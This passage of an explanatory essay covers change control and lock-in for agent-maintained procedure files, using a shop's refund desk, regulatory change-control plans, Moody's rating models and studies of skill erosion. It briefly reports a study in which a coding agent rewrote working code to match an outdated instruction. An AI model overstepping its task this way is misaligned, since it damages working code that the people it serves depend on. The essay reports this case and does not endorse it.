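In the United States, OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) introduced such rules for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. OSHA is the federal workplace-safety agency. The current text, which appears in the government's online code of regulations as eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers changes to procedures as well as to equipment and chemicals. Before any change, the employer must consider:

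- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes needed in the operating procedures
- how long the change will last or take
- who has to authorize it

The employer must also train the affected workers before the changed process starts up, and certify every year that the operating procedures are current and accurate. At least every five years, a team must review the hazards of the whole process again. The team must include someone with experience of that process. At the refund desk, that would be Dana or one of her colleagues.

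The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the existing design specification, such as a new valve of the same type. Skill files have no obvious equivalent, because even rewording a sentence or switching to a newer model can change how the desk decides cases. A shop that wanted such an exemption would first need a specification, such as a set of test cases that every version must decide the same way.

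Going through all five considerations makes sense for a chemical plant, where a mistake can kill people, but doing so for an agent that proposes edits every night would either stop most changes or become a formality. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an approach better suited to frequent changes. The maker of a medical device must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker of a device that uses AI can instead describe future changes in a plan that the FDA authorizes together with the device. The plan lists the specific changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks, including their combined effect.

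The maker sets the passing score for each change before testing it, and keeps the test data separate from the data used to develop the change. It compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Comparing it with the original helps catch small losses that could each pass unnoticed but add up over several versions. If a change fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out. A maker that wants to change the plan itself will generally need a new authorization, so it cannot relax its own tests when a change fails them. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorized plan can face legal action.

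The FDA will consider plans for changes that software makes automatically, and suggests setting clear limits on how far those changes can go. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the edition in force since August 2025, asks for the same three parts. Other countries may follow, since an international forum of device regulators has finalized principles for adopting such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). Most of the plans the FDA had reviewed by 2024 were for machine-learning devices, whose outputs are often easier to score than an agent's written instructions. In August 2026, the FDA was still asking the public how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

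The kitchenware shop could write a small plan of this kind in an afternoon. The maintaining agent might be allowed to correct a carrier's address, add examples of damaged goods or shorten an explanation, as long as the new file passes a replay of old cases the agent has never seen. Changes to the $150 limit, the photograph rule, the recall rule or the replay test would need a person's approval. Dana and her colleagues would then spend their time deciding which kinds of edits are safe instead of approving every edit.

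Such a plan covers only the changes its authors thought of. It would not cover changing the rule to count the 30 days from delivery, because nobody had realized late parcels were a problem when the shop wrote the rule. The agent would have to send that edit to Dana, who would need enough time to read it properly.

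## Why procedures become hard to change

Dana might agree that the 30 days should run from delivery but still reject the edit, because the shop's website gives the limit as 30 days from purchase, finance uses purchase dates to forecast refunds, and the garden desk works from a copy of the old rule. This could be an early sign of lock-in, where past choices make switching to a better alternative unlikely.

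A procedure can stay the same for years without being locked in. If nobody has thought of anything better than the 30-day limit, or if a better rule wouldn't be worth the effort and expense of switching, the shop is right to keep the old one. Customers, staff and other agents can also plan around a rule that doesn't change. A delay isn't always a sign of lock-in either, since the shop may already have decided to count from delivery and be waiting six weeks for someone to update the website. To show that a procedure is locked in, a critic needs evidence that an alternative would be worth switching to and that the organization is still unlikely to adopt it.

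### Early leads and dependent procedures

The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur made the idea well known in the 1980s. David's example, from 1985, was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. In Arthur's 1989 model, people choose one after another between two technologies, and each choice makes the chosen technology more valuable to the next person, an effect economists call increasing returns. If several early choosers happen to prefer the same technology, its lead can grow until people who prefer the other one choose it too, even if it is the worse of the two.

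Real examples are harder to establish. Liebowitz and Margolis argued in 1990 that there was little good evidence the rival Dvorak keyboard was faster, so QWERTY may have lasted because it was good enough.

Inside a firm, increasing returns to a procedure often come from other procedures that build on it. Suppose the refund desk picked its reason codes when only its own staff read them. Since then, an agent has begun to bill carriers from the codes, finance has built a monthly report on them, and the garden desk has copied them. Switching to a clearer list would now require changes in three other places. If each change has an independent 90% chance of approval, the chance that all three are approved is about 73%. With ten dependent procedures, it falls to about 35%.

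An agent can make the codes easier to change by searching the skill library for every file that uses them and drafting all the edits together. But agents also write new files quickly, and each new file may depend on the old codes. Some systems and people outside the library also depend on them, such as a carrier's computer system or staff who can no longer do the work by hand.

### The competency trap

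Levitt and March described a form of lock-in, the competency trap, that can occur even when no other procedures depend on the one in use. An organization gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it keeps using it and becomes better at it. As a result, it never gains enough experience with the superior procedure to make that procedure worth using.

Suppose procedure A handles 90% of cases correctly. Procedure B starts at 80% and would rise steadily to 95% over its first 100 uses.

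| Uses of B | B's success rate at that point | Extra failures so far, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 50 | 87.5% | 3.1 |
| 67 | 90% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 95% | 2.5 |
| 150 | 95% | 0 |
| 500 | 95% | 17.5 fewer |

Over its first 100 uses, B succeeds 87.5% of the time on average, so it fails 12.5 times where A would have failed 10 times. After that, B fails one time fewer than A in every 20 uses, which makes up for the 2.5 extra failures within 50 more uses. A desk with 100 cases a day would be better off with B by the end of the second day. But an organization that compared only today's scores would always keep A, and so would one that ran a trial and averaged B's results over its first 100 cases.

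The shop doesn't know in advance that B will improve. If B stayed at 80%, trying it 100 times would cause 10 extra failures. Whether B is worth trying therefore depends on how many cases will follow. If the shop expects to use the better procedure for another 1,000 cases, a procedure that improves as B does would save 47.5 failures overall, so it is worth trying if its chance of improving is above about 17%. For 10,000 further cases, a 2% chance is enough.

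The trap can also arise with agents, because an agent's file improves with use even though the agent doesn't become practiced the way a clerk does. The refund file is at version 41, and each revision dealt with some awkward case. A promotion test that compares it with a completely new procedure will usually favor the old file, because it has had 40 rounds of repairs while the new one has had none. This can happen even if the new approach could become better.

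Agents can make it easier to switch to B. The shop could run B on several hundred old cases overnight and have the agent revise it after each failure, before any customer is affected. This test would not reveal early failures that happen because customers or staff are not yet used to B.

### Pairs that kept their first strategy

In a 1997 experiment, Massimo Egidi and Alessandro Narduzzo used the card game Target the Two to test how early experience shapes later choices. The game has two strategies, which are to let either Colorkeeper or Numberkeeper finish the hand. According to Bonini and Egidi's *Cognitive traps in individual and organizational behavior*, 30 pairs first played 15 hands that were easier to solve with one strategy, and another 30 pairs played 15 hands that favored the other. All the pairs then played the same 27 hands.

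Over those 27 hands, the two strategies took the same number of moves, but each group continued to use its practiced strategy more often. Ten of the 60 pairs used only one strategy, and they performed better than the pairs that switched. Bonini and Egidi attribute this to a partner's moves being easier to read when the strategy is fixed. When Colorkeeper swaps a card for the one lying face up, a flexible partner can't tell whether Colorkeeper wants the new card or is offering the old one.

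The experiment is therefore good evidence that the effects of early practice last, but its main result does not show that the pairs did worse because of them. Bonini and Egidi looked for such a loss in a second experiment, with 54 pairs. After similar training, the pairs played some "trap hands", in which the familiar strategy led to a dead end. In one, the two of clubs lay face up and Numberkeeper already held the two of hearts, the winning card. Pairs trained to let Numberkeeper finish would normally have Colorkeeper take the two of clubs and place it on the target. But here the target held a heart, so Colorkeeper could not place a club there. Of the 23 pairs that had learned this strategy well, 9 fell into the trap, as did 10 of the 21 that had learned the opposite strategy and faced its own trap hand.

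In the one-player version that Attanasi and colleagues ran at the music festival, people who had not mastered the first 16 hands were faster if they kept to the familiar strategy, while those who experimented often missed the best solution. Among people who had mastered those hands, the experimenters were slower but needed fewer moves. An agent that can work out both strategies in a moment resembles the second group, so it has less reason to stick to one. It may still have a reason if other agents or staff need to predict what it will do.

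### Rules are easier to add than to delete

Lock-in can also build up one rule at a time. James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou studied this in *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), using records of when Stanford University created, revised or dropped its written rules. In related work from 1998, Schulz found that new rules appeared less often as the number of existing rules grew. A plausible reason is that existing rules already cover many of the problems that come up.

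Instruction files for coding agents do not seem to slow down in the same way. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in the files of 1,867 software projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's life. Outside major rewrites, each saved change added a net 4.7 instructions. *Agent READMEs* (2025) also found that these files develop mainly through small additions, although *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found no clear pattern in when or how often they change.

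Chakrabarti found that the chance that someone would delete a rule halved about every three saved changes. We would expect the reverse if projects dropped rules because they had gone out of date, since old rules would then be more likely to disappear than new ones. Suppose a new rule has a 6% chance of deletion at the next change. If that chance stayed constant, fewer than one rule in twenty would survive 50 changes. If it halves every three changes, about three quarters of the rules will survive indefinitely, unless someone rewrites the whole file.

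Chakrabarti argues that procedures become hard to change because people forget why a rule is there. Adding a rule takes a minute, but a maintainer who doesn't know its purpose can't safely remove it. Consistent with this, people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, and files that recorded some reasons had 33% fewer wholesale rewrites. These are correlations, and careful teams may both record reasons and keep their files organized.

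Stronger support comes from an experiment in which agents maintained a list of instructions for another agent without knowing all the requirements it had to meet. Some maintainers could attach a comment to each instruction explaining the failure that prompted it, and only later maintainers would see these comments. After 51 rounds, the lists with comments were 1.4% longer than a reference list, while those without were 211.3% longer. Both met 44% of the hidden requirements. In a shorter test without comments, Opus 5, the more capable maintainer, ended with a far longer list than Haiku 4.5, so better models alone may not solve this problem.

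In the real projects, about two thirds of the lost instructions disappeared in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file. After their first rewrite, the 52 files that Chakrabarti followed grew again, by 4.8% per saved change compared with 2.8% before. One regional water law went through a similar cycle of gradual expansion and rapid collapse over 90 years.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports the same growth in a personal collection of documents that three agent tools edited daily. In two weeks, the main rule file went from 916 to 3,543 words. An automatic size limit then shrank it, but much of the text moved into skill files. The total reached 17,366 words before Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cut it by 32%, and three weeks later it had grown by 27%. The documents grew even though agents needed a person's permission to edit a rule. The study covers only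 one person's system over six weeks, so it is most useful as a close view of how the growth happens.

Many other files never change. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count from 441 company projects, in which developers never modified 73.8% of the agent configuration files after first saving them. An outdated file can then impede the work. In the paper's own experiment, one agent rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction, which is the reverse of the risk with OpenAI's doc-gardening agent.

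### Constant updates at Moody's

Frequent editing would prevent this kind of neglect, but an organization can keep updating its procedures and still fail to adapt. *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia*, by Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, examines how this happened at Moody's, a credit rating agency, before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's grades investments by how likely they are to pay what they promise. At the time, many of these investments were slices of pools of home loans. Each pool paid its investors in a fixed order, so the slices paid first were the safest and often received the top grade, AAA.

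Moody's had used a mathematical model to rate mortgage securities since 1996. It introduced a more detailed model, M3, in 2003. In 2006 it began marketing a version for subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weaker credit. Staff gave the models new economic data every quarter, but in July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities from 2006. By mid-2008 it had downgraded 83% of AAA mortgage slices.

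Omidvar and colleagues used testimony, emails and official investigations to trace the failure to four mechanisms. The first is "bounded retheorization", which means adjusting a model without rethinking the theory behind it. For its subprime model, Moody's reused the part of M3 that simulated the economy. One developer reasoned that unemployment in Texas is the same whatever the type of mortgage. Analysts also estimated subprime losses from the history of safer loans. Moody's chief credit officer later testified that years of success may have led managers to "merely fine-tune the existing system".

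Moody's also kept trusting the same data after its meaning had changed, which Omidvar and colleagues call "sedimentation of assumptions". Lenders had begun to ask borrowers for less proof of income, and borrowers had learned how to raise their credit scores artificially, but ratings still relied on the lenders' data and the scores. Analysts also counted about 12 million subprime loans as safer ones. The official inquiry reported that correcting this assumption would have raised the predicted rate of late payments by 86%.

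The third mechanism was "simulation of the unknown future". Moody's tested loans under 1,250 economic scenarios, which made staff confident that they had covered the possibilities. But each simulation started from recent history, and each later period was based on the one before. National house prices had long been stable, so a large national fall carried little weight in the scenarios, and prices then fell by nearly 40%.

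Moody's divided the work among specialists, and nobody was responsible for the whole. Mathematicians built the simulation, analysts set some of its values by judgment, and rating committees adjusted the results. Committee chairs disagreed about how much protection a slice needed for a AAA rating. One developer warned in 2007 that as analysts added more ad hoc rules, the models were increasingly reproducing what analysts already expected.

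Omidvar and colleagues chose Moody's because it was an extreme failure, and many of the witnesses were explaining their own past decisions after the crash. The issuers of these securities also paid Moody's to rate them, which gave managers a commercial reason to leave a generous model unchanged. The case shows how constant updates and a failure to adapt can occur together, but not how much of the failure came from these mechanisms.

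The first three could easily affect an agent that edits a file every night. Suppose customers start using image generators to make convincing pictures of cracked teapots. Damage claims rise, and the agent starts requiring two photographs, then a photograph that includes the parcel label. Each edit passes a replay of old cases, in which nearly all the photographs were real. The changes are sensible, but the file still rests on the assumption that a photograph shows real damage. A manager who saw thirty edits in a month would probably think the procedure was up to date.

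The fourth mechanism is less certain to carry over. One agent could read every file at the shop, while no specialist at Moody's could have read all the rating models. But if the shop assigns a separate agent to maintain each file and limits what that agent can see, it recreates the division among specialists at Moody's.

Moody's also took about three years to develop M3, while an agent could take a few minutes to draft a refund procedure that doesn't use photographs. That makes the procedure much easier to rethink, but someone still has to suspect that photographs are the problem, and the approval test has to be able to detect an improvement.

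### When old evidence delays a change

Keeping good records can also make procedures hard to change. Wang simulated a team that chooses one of three workflows in each of 48 rounds. The standard workflow gets 20% of tasks wrong and the broad one 16%. The specialized workflow gets 8% of one type of task wrong and 46% of the other, or 27% overall because the two types are equally common. The team checks samples from all three workflows before each choice. Each task is worth one unit, minus three units per error and the costs of production and checking.

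In a stable setting, a team that kept all its evidence earned more per task than a team that used only the current round's checks (0.480 versus 0.452), because keeping the evidence helped it pick the broad workflow more consistently.

In another version, the specialized workflow improves just before round 25. From then on, it gets only 8% of each type wrong, which makes it the best choice.

| Evidence the team uses | Value per task, all 48 rounds | Value per task, last 8 rounds |
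|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | 0.480 | 0.483 |
| Previous 8 rounds and the current one | 0.576 | 0.722 |
| Current round only | 0.583 | 0.712 |

A short calculation shows why the first team did so badly. When the change comes, it has 24 rounds of evidence that the specialized workflow gets 27% wrong. After n more rounds, the average error rate in its records is

(24 × 27% + n × 8%) / (24 + n).

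This falls below the broad workflow's 16% only when n is greater than 33, but the simulation has 24 rounds left. The team with a limited window needs about six rounds.

At the refund desk, an agent that learns from three years of records could keep treating a carrier as reliable long after its main depot changed owners. Using only recent cases would help, but it would also discard the few cases that show why the recall rule matters. If the shop knows what changed and when, it can do better by discarding only the evidence that the change affects. After the depot changes owners, for example, the shop could discard the carrier's old breakage rates but keep the old recall cases.

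Wang chose the simulation's error rates, costs and timing, and its setting changes only once. The simulation shows that keeping and discarding evidence both have drawbacks, but a firm would need to know how often its own conditions change before it could sensibly decide how much past evidence to keep.

### Why agents might avoid lock-in

Agent-written procedures could plausibly be easier to change than human-written ones. Agents have no old habits to unlearn and no status to protect. They can also draft a complete alternative for very little money, which removes a common excuse for keeping an old procedure.

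New models may also prompt firms to throw old files away. In *Vibing Drupal*, software developer Rockowitz describes deleting a main instruction file and a whole folder of skills after switching to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Rockowitz saw no significant decline in quality after removing one set of coding advice, and recommends being ready to start over with each new model.

In a similar test, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated five tasks in which agents had previously failed, each with and without the fix that had followed the failure. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, completed four of them. In three of those four, the failure did not recur even without the fix. For example, the model checked the newest entry in a log before reporting a decision, even without the written rule requiring it. In the fourth, agents still left outdated numbers in other documents whenever the automatic check for them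 was off. This is early evidence that some rules stay in place after they are no longer needed, but there were only three runs per condition, and two of the three tasks where the failure did not recur never really tested the fix.

Some rules, however, record an organization's decisions rather than make up for a weakness in the model. Rockowitz kept the instructions that agents must label their work as AI-assisted and let a person review it. A more capable model might no longer need the refund desk's explanation of how to count 30 days, but it would still need to be told that the shop wants 30 days and not 60. If the shop deletes the whole file at each new model, it loses its own decisions along with the outdated advice. It could avoid this by keeping the two in separate files.

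Slow change can also be useful. Yi, Knudsen and Becker (2016), in *Inertia in Routines*, modeled an organization as a set of routines that depend on one another. They found that slower change in individual routines can help the organization adapt, because delays alter the order in which changes take effect, and some of the new orders are useful. Suppose an agent proposes to drop the photograph rule in March, and the carrier starts photographing every parcel in May. If the shop drops the rule at once, false claims may rise, and the shop may conclude that the idea was bad. If approval takes until June, the same edit works because the carrier is already taking photographs. This result comes from a theoretical model, and it doesn't imply that every edit should be slowed down.

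### Expiry dates and fresh starts

A shop that wants to keep the recall rule but not every old rule could give each rule an expiry date. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi proposes recording which model version made a rule necessary and when to test the rule again. In the test, an agent repeats the original task without the rule. The study's 30 main test sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

Three runs are too few to justify retiring an important rule. If a failure still happens half the time, one three-run test in eight will show no failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the shop would need about 300 runs without a failure. At the same cost per session, those runs would cost roughly $35 per rule, or $1,400 for a file with 40 rules. The shop could perhaps afford this each time it changes models, but not every night.

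Rules may also overlap. Chakrabarti points out that if two instructions prevent the same failure, each looks useless when an agent removes only that one, but removing both does harm. With 40 rules there are more than a trillion possible combinations, so nobody can test them all. The shop could instead remove one rule at a time and run each new test with the earlier deletions in place. This may not find the shortest possible file, but it would avoid deleting both rules by mistake.

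When a rule reaches its date, it should be reviewed, and it should stay in force until the review is finished. Automatic deletion might suit a note about a carrier's holiday hours, but it would be reckless for the recall rule. If the shop reviews each of its 40 rules once a year, Dana and her colleagues will review fewer than one a week. Agents could prepare these reviews. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) describes an existing system, RuleEvolve, that writes, tests and prunes coding rules according to how well agents perform with them.

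Rewriting the file from scratch is quicker, and some projects have done it to save space. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes a project that cut its file from 598 lines to 149. But Chakrabarti found signs that such cuts remove too much. In 11 real projects, rewrites reduced the average file from 111 instructions to 27, and the share of requirements that agents met fell from 42.1% to 37.5%. When an agent instead pruned the original files using reconstructed reasons, 92 instructions remained and agents met 44.2% of requirements. The test was small and used language models as judges, but it suggests that careful pruning works better than rewriting.

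A fresh draft could be more useful as an alternative to test against the current file. Once a year, the shop could have an agent write a refund procedure from the shop's goals and a sample of cases, without seeing the current file. The agent would revise the draft over several hundred replayed cases, and the shop would then compare it with the current file on cases that are new to both. This avoids the competency trap because the new procedure has time to improve before the comparison.

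A new draft would not necessarily avoid what happened at Moody's. If the agent writing it learns from the same log, it will probably also assume that a photograph shows real damage. The shop can check this assumption only with evidence from outside the log, for example by asking fifty customers to return the items they photographed and having someone inspect the returns.

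## What people stop knowing when agents write the procedures

Whoever inspects the returned teapots must be able to tell a crack made in transit from one made deliberately with a hammer. The refund desk's staff learned this sort of thing over years of handling claims, and they may stop learning it once agents handle the claims and write the instructions.

Staff could lose the skill of doing the work, such as handling a late damage claim from the first message to the payment. They could also lose the skill of judging the work, which they need to recognize when an agent's decision is wrong or a proposed rule will cause trouble. And they could miss out on the understanding that people gain by writing a procedure themselves.

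People can lose one kind of skill and keep another. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Almost all of the skill at a refund desk is also in the thinking.

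### Learning by writing it down

The idea that people learn from writing a procedure comes from Zollo and Winter's *From Organizational Routines to Dynamic Capabilities*, an early version of their 2002 article *Deliberate Learning and the Evolution of Dynamic Capabilities*. The paper describes three ways an organization learns. People accumulate experience by doing the work, articulate it by discussing what went well or badly, and codify it by putting their conclusions into a manual, checklist or piece of software.

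Managers usually want a manual so that other people can follow it, but Zollo and Winter argue that writing it also teaches the writers. To write an instruction, they have to decide which action suits which conditions, which makes them state their assumptions and think about what causes a good result. Repeating a task, by contrast, makes people better at it but tends to make them less aware of why they do it that way.

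If Dana and her colleagues had to write the photograph rule themselves, one might say that the photograph is there to discourage people who claim every month, and another that the shop needs it to bill the carrier. These purposes suggest different rules for an honest customer who has thrown the pieces away, so the four of them would have to talk it through. An agent might draft a rule that serves both purposes well, but the staff would never have discussed what the photograph is for.

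Writing procedures also takes time away from the work, and a formal procedure can make an organization more rigid. Zollo and Winter compare two companies known for managing alliances with other firms. Hewlett-Packard built a database of its past alliances, wrote a review of each one, and condensed the lessons into a 400-page binder. Corning chose not to write its practices down and relied on experience and apprenticeship. Both approaches seemed to work, although Corning's was more vulnerable to people leaving.

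Zollo and Winter hypothesized that writing is most worthwhile for tasks that are rare or vary a lot from one case to the next. With a frequent task, they argued, people can remember what worked last time, and meeting after every case would leave too little time for the work itself. In a 2004 study of 228 acquisitions by US banks, Zollo and Harbir Singh found that banks did better when they had codified how to integrate the firms they bought, while experience of earlier acquisitions made no clear difference. But the study can't show whether the banks benefited from writing the documents or from having them, and if an agent wrote the documents, the banks would miss any benefit that came from writing them.

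A small experiment in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) comes closer to separating the two. Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with a chatbot, a search engine or neither. Afterwards, 15 of the 18 people in the chatbot group could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Understanding a procedure involves much more than remembering a sentence, so this result only weakly supports Zollo and Winter's argument.

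### How the loss builds up

Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators lose skill without practice, yet they need more skill than usual in the abnormal situations where they have to step in. Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the work by doing it, and later generations would not have.

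The four people at the refund desk belong to that first generation. Suppose they once handled all 100 requests a day between them, and one request in 500 concerned a recalled product. Each person would have handled a recall about once every 20 working days. If agents now close 90 of the requests and pass on 10, chosen for reasons unrelated to recalls, each person handles one about once every 200 working days.

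The shop could send every recall to a person, which would keep the staff in practice with recalls, but they would still see few ordinary cases to compare them with. Dana suspected the carrier's depot because she had seen two other breakages from it that week. If the broken items had been cheap mugs, an agent might have closed both cases without her seeing them.

Newcomers may also learn less from their colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers, most of whom said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, though they still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. Agents that write procedures could answer those questions too, which would remove much of the remaining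 reason to ask. Some of the juniors protected themselves with personal rules, such as never using a function they did not understand.

If a quarter of the desk's staff leave each year, only about one of the four will still be there after five years (0.75^5 ≈ 24%). The replacements for the other three will have learned the job by supervising agents. They will probably find fewer faults in drafts, so the drafts will seem better than they are, and the shop may give staff less time to read them. Staff will then rely on the file even more.

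### An accounting firm without its software

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) followed this process at an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. They held 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers at the software supplier and an expert from the national accountants' association.

Some of the firm's accountants worked out how much value their clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lost each year. The rules for company accounts differ from those for tax, and an accountant has to keep track of the difference for years. In 2008 the firm began using a program that did the calculations and produced a finished tax report.

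The firm took precautions. One accountant attended outside training and taught the others, and the program included explanations of its calculations. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one recalled not paying attention during the internal training. They stopped checking the reports they were legally responsible for. When the tax office sent questions, one accountant pasted in the answers the program suggested. The program was reliable and its supplier kept it up to date with the law, so nothing went wrong for seven years.

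In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that lacked these functions, because they wanted the same software everywhere. The accountant who had attended the training left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of rules, because the accountants had not known that the old program had been recording them or that anyone needed to. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old supplier to correct the reports.

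The accountants relearned the work by studying the law, reconstructing the program's logic from old files and spreadsheets, and solving example cases in workshops. Training became compulsory, and the accountants wrote their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. This fits the idea that writing helps people learn, though the manuals were only one of several measures.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied mostly on people's memories, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the firm introduced the program. Two of the accountants had joined around then, so they may never have learned the finer points that the firm later missed. Rinta-Kahila (2024) later added that the accounting manager still considered the automation highly beneficial and thought the team had simply become complacent.

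Anyone can read a skill file, which is an important advantage over this program. If an agent had kept the accounting procedure in plain text, the step that everyone forgot would still have been written down after the software was gone. But the program's explanations had also been available to read for seven years, and people forgot the step anyway.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The most widely discussed measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. The centers used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done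 without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

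The patients had changed as well. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists. They examined almost twice as many patients in the second period as in the first. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they had the software, although that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas. The decline in detection without the software remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the study was not randomized and other differences could explain it.

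If the decline was real, the doctors may have paid less attention when the software was off, which is the explanation Budzyń and colleagues favor. The doctors had probably not forgotten how to look, because they averaged 27.6 years of experience, the second period lasted only about three months, and they still did almost half of their examinations without AI.

A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using similar software, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

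| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the less experienced doctors, the software improved detection while it was on. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the harm could disappear once they stop using the software.

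The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not fall after the software was introduced, but the study lasted three years, and doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. So far, the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is weak.

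### Programmers learning a new library

The evidence is stronger for people who have not yet learned a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. All of them knew the programming language Python, but they had to use Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

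In a study by Shen and Tamkin, people who used an AI coding assistant averaged 50% on a quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a lot of time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to solve them.

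The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more as they went on | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked it only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
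| Had it write code, then worked to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked about concepts took only slightly longer than those who handed the coding to the assistant, and they scored much higher on the quiz. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. Each row also covers only a handful of people. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is much less capable than current models. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

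Italy's block on ChatGPT suggests that people can still work without an AI tool after using it for a short time. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub when the block took effect. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports their finding that, without ChatGPT, less experienced users worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced users became slightly slower at routine tasks. The block came only a few months after ChatGPT's release, so users had had little time to lose skills.

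In all these studies, AI did the work or helped with it. If an agent wrote a shop's procedure but people still handled every claim, the staff would keep their practice. One can infer from Zollo and Winter's argument that they would still lose some understanding, but these studies do not test that.

### What the Fogbank records left out

An organization might accept that its staff will forget things if it has good records. Relying on records can go wrong, as it did with Fogbank, a classified material that the US government made in the 1980s for nuclear warheads. The government later closed the plant. When it needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76 warhead, the agency responsible, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had few records of the process and almost all the expert staff had left, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report quoted by Fox News.

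The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* recounts that engineers developed a process in March 2007 that seemed to work, but the material had problems in the final tests. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008, and that the NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems.

Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the cause in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009). One of the original raw materials had contained an impurity that was essential to the finished product, and modern cleaning removed it. The people who first made Fogbank had not known that the impurity was essential, so better records of what they knew would not have included this fact. People who understood the chemistry had to discover it.

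The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts more of the blame on management. It argues that the GAO report shows a badly run program rather than a lack of technical expertise. GAO did find that the NNSA had a plan for reducing this risk but failed to carry it out effectively. The NNSA said that such difficulties are normal when a complex material goes back into production, and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

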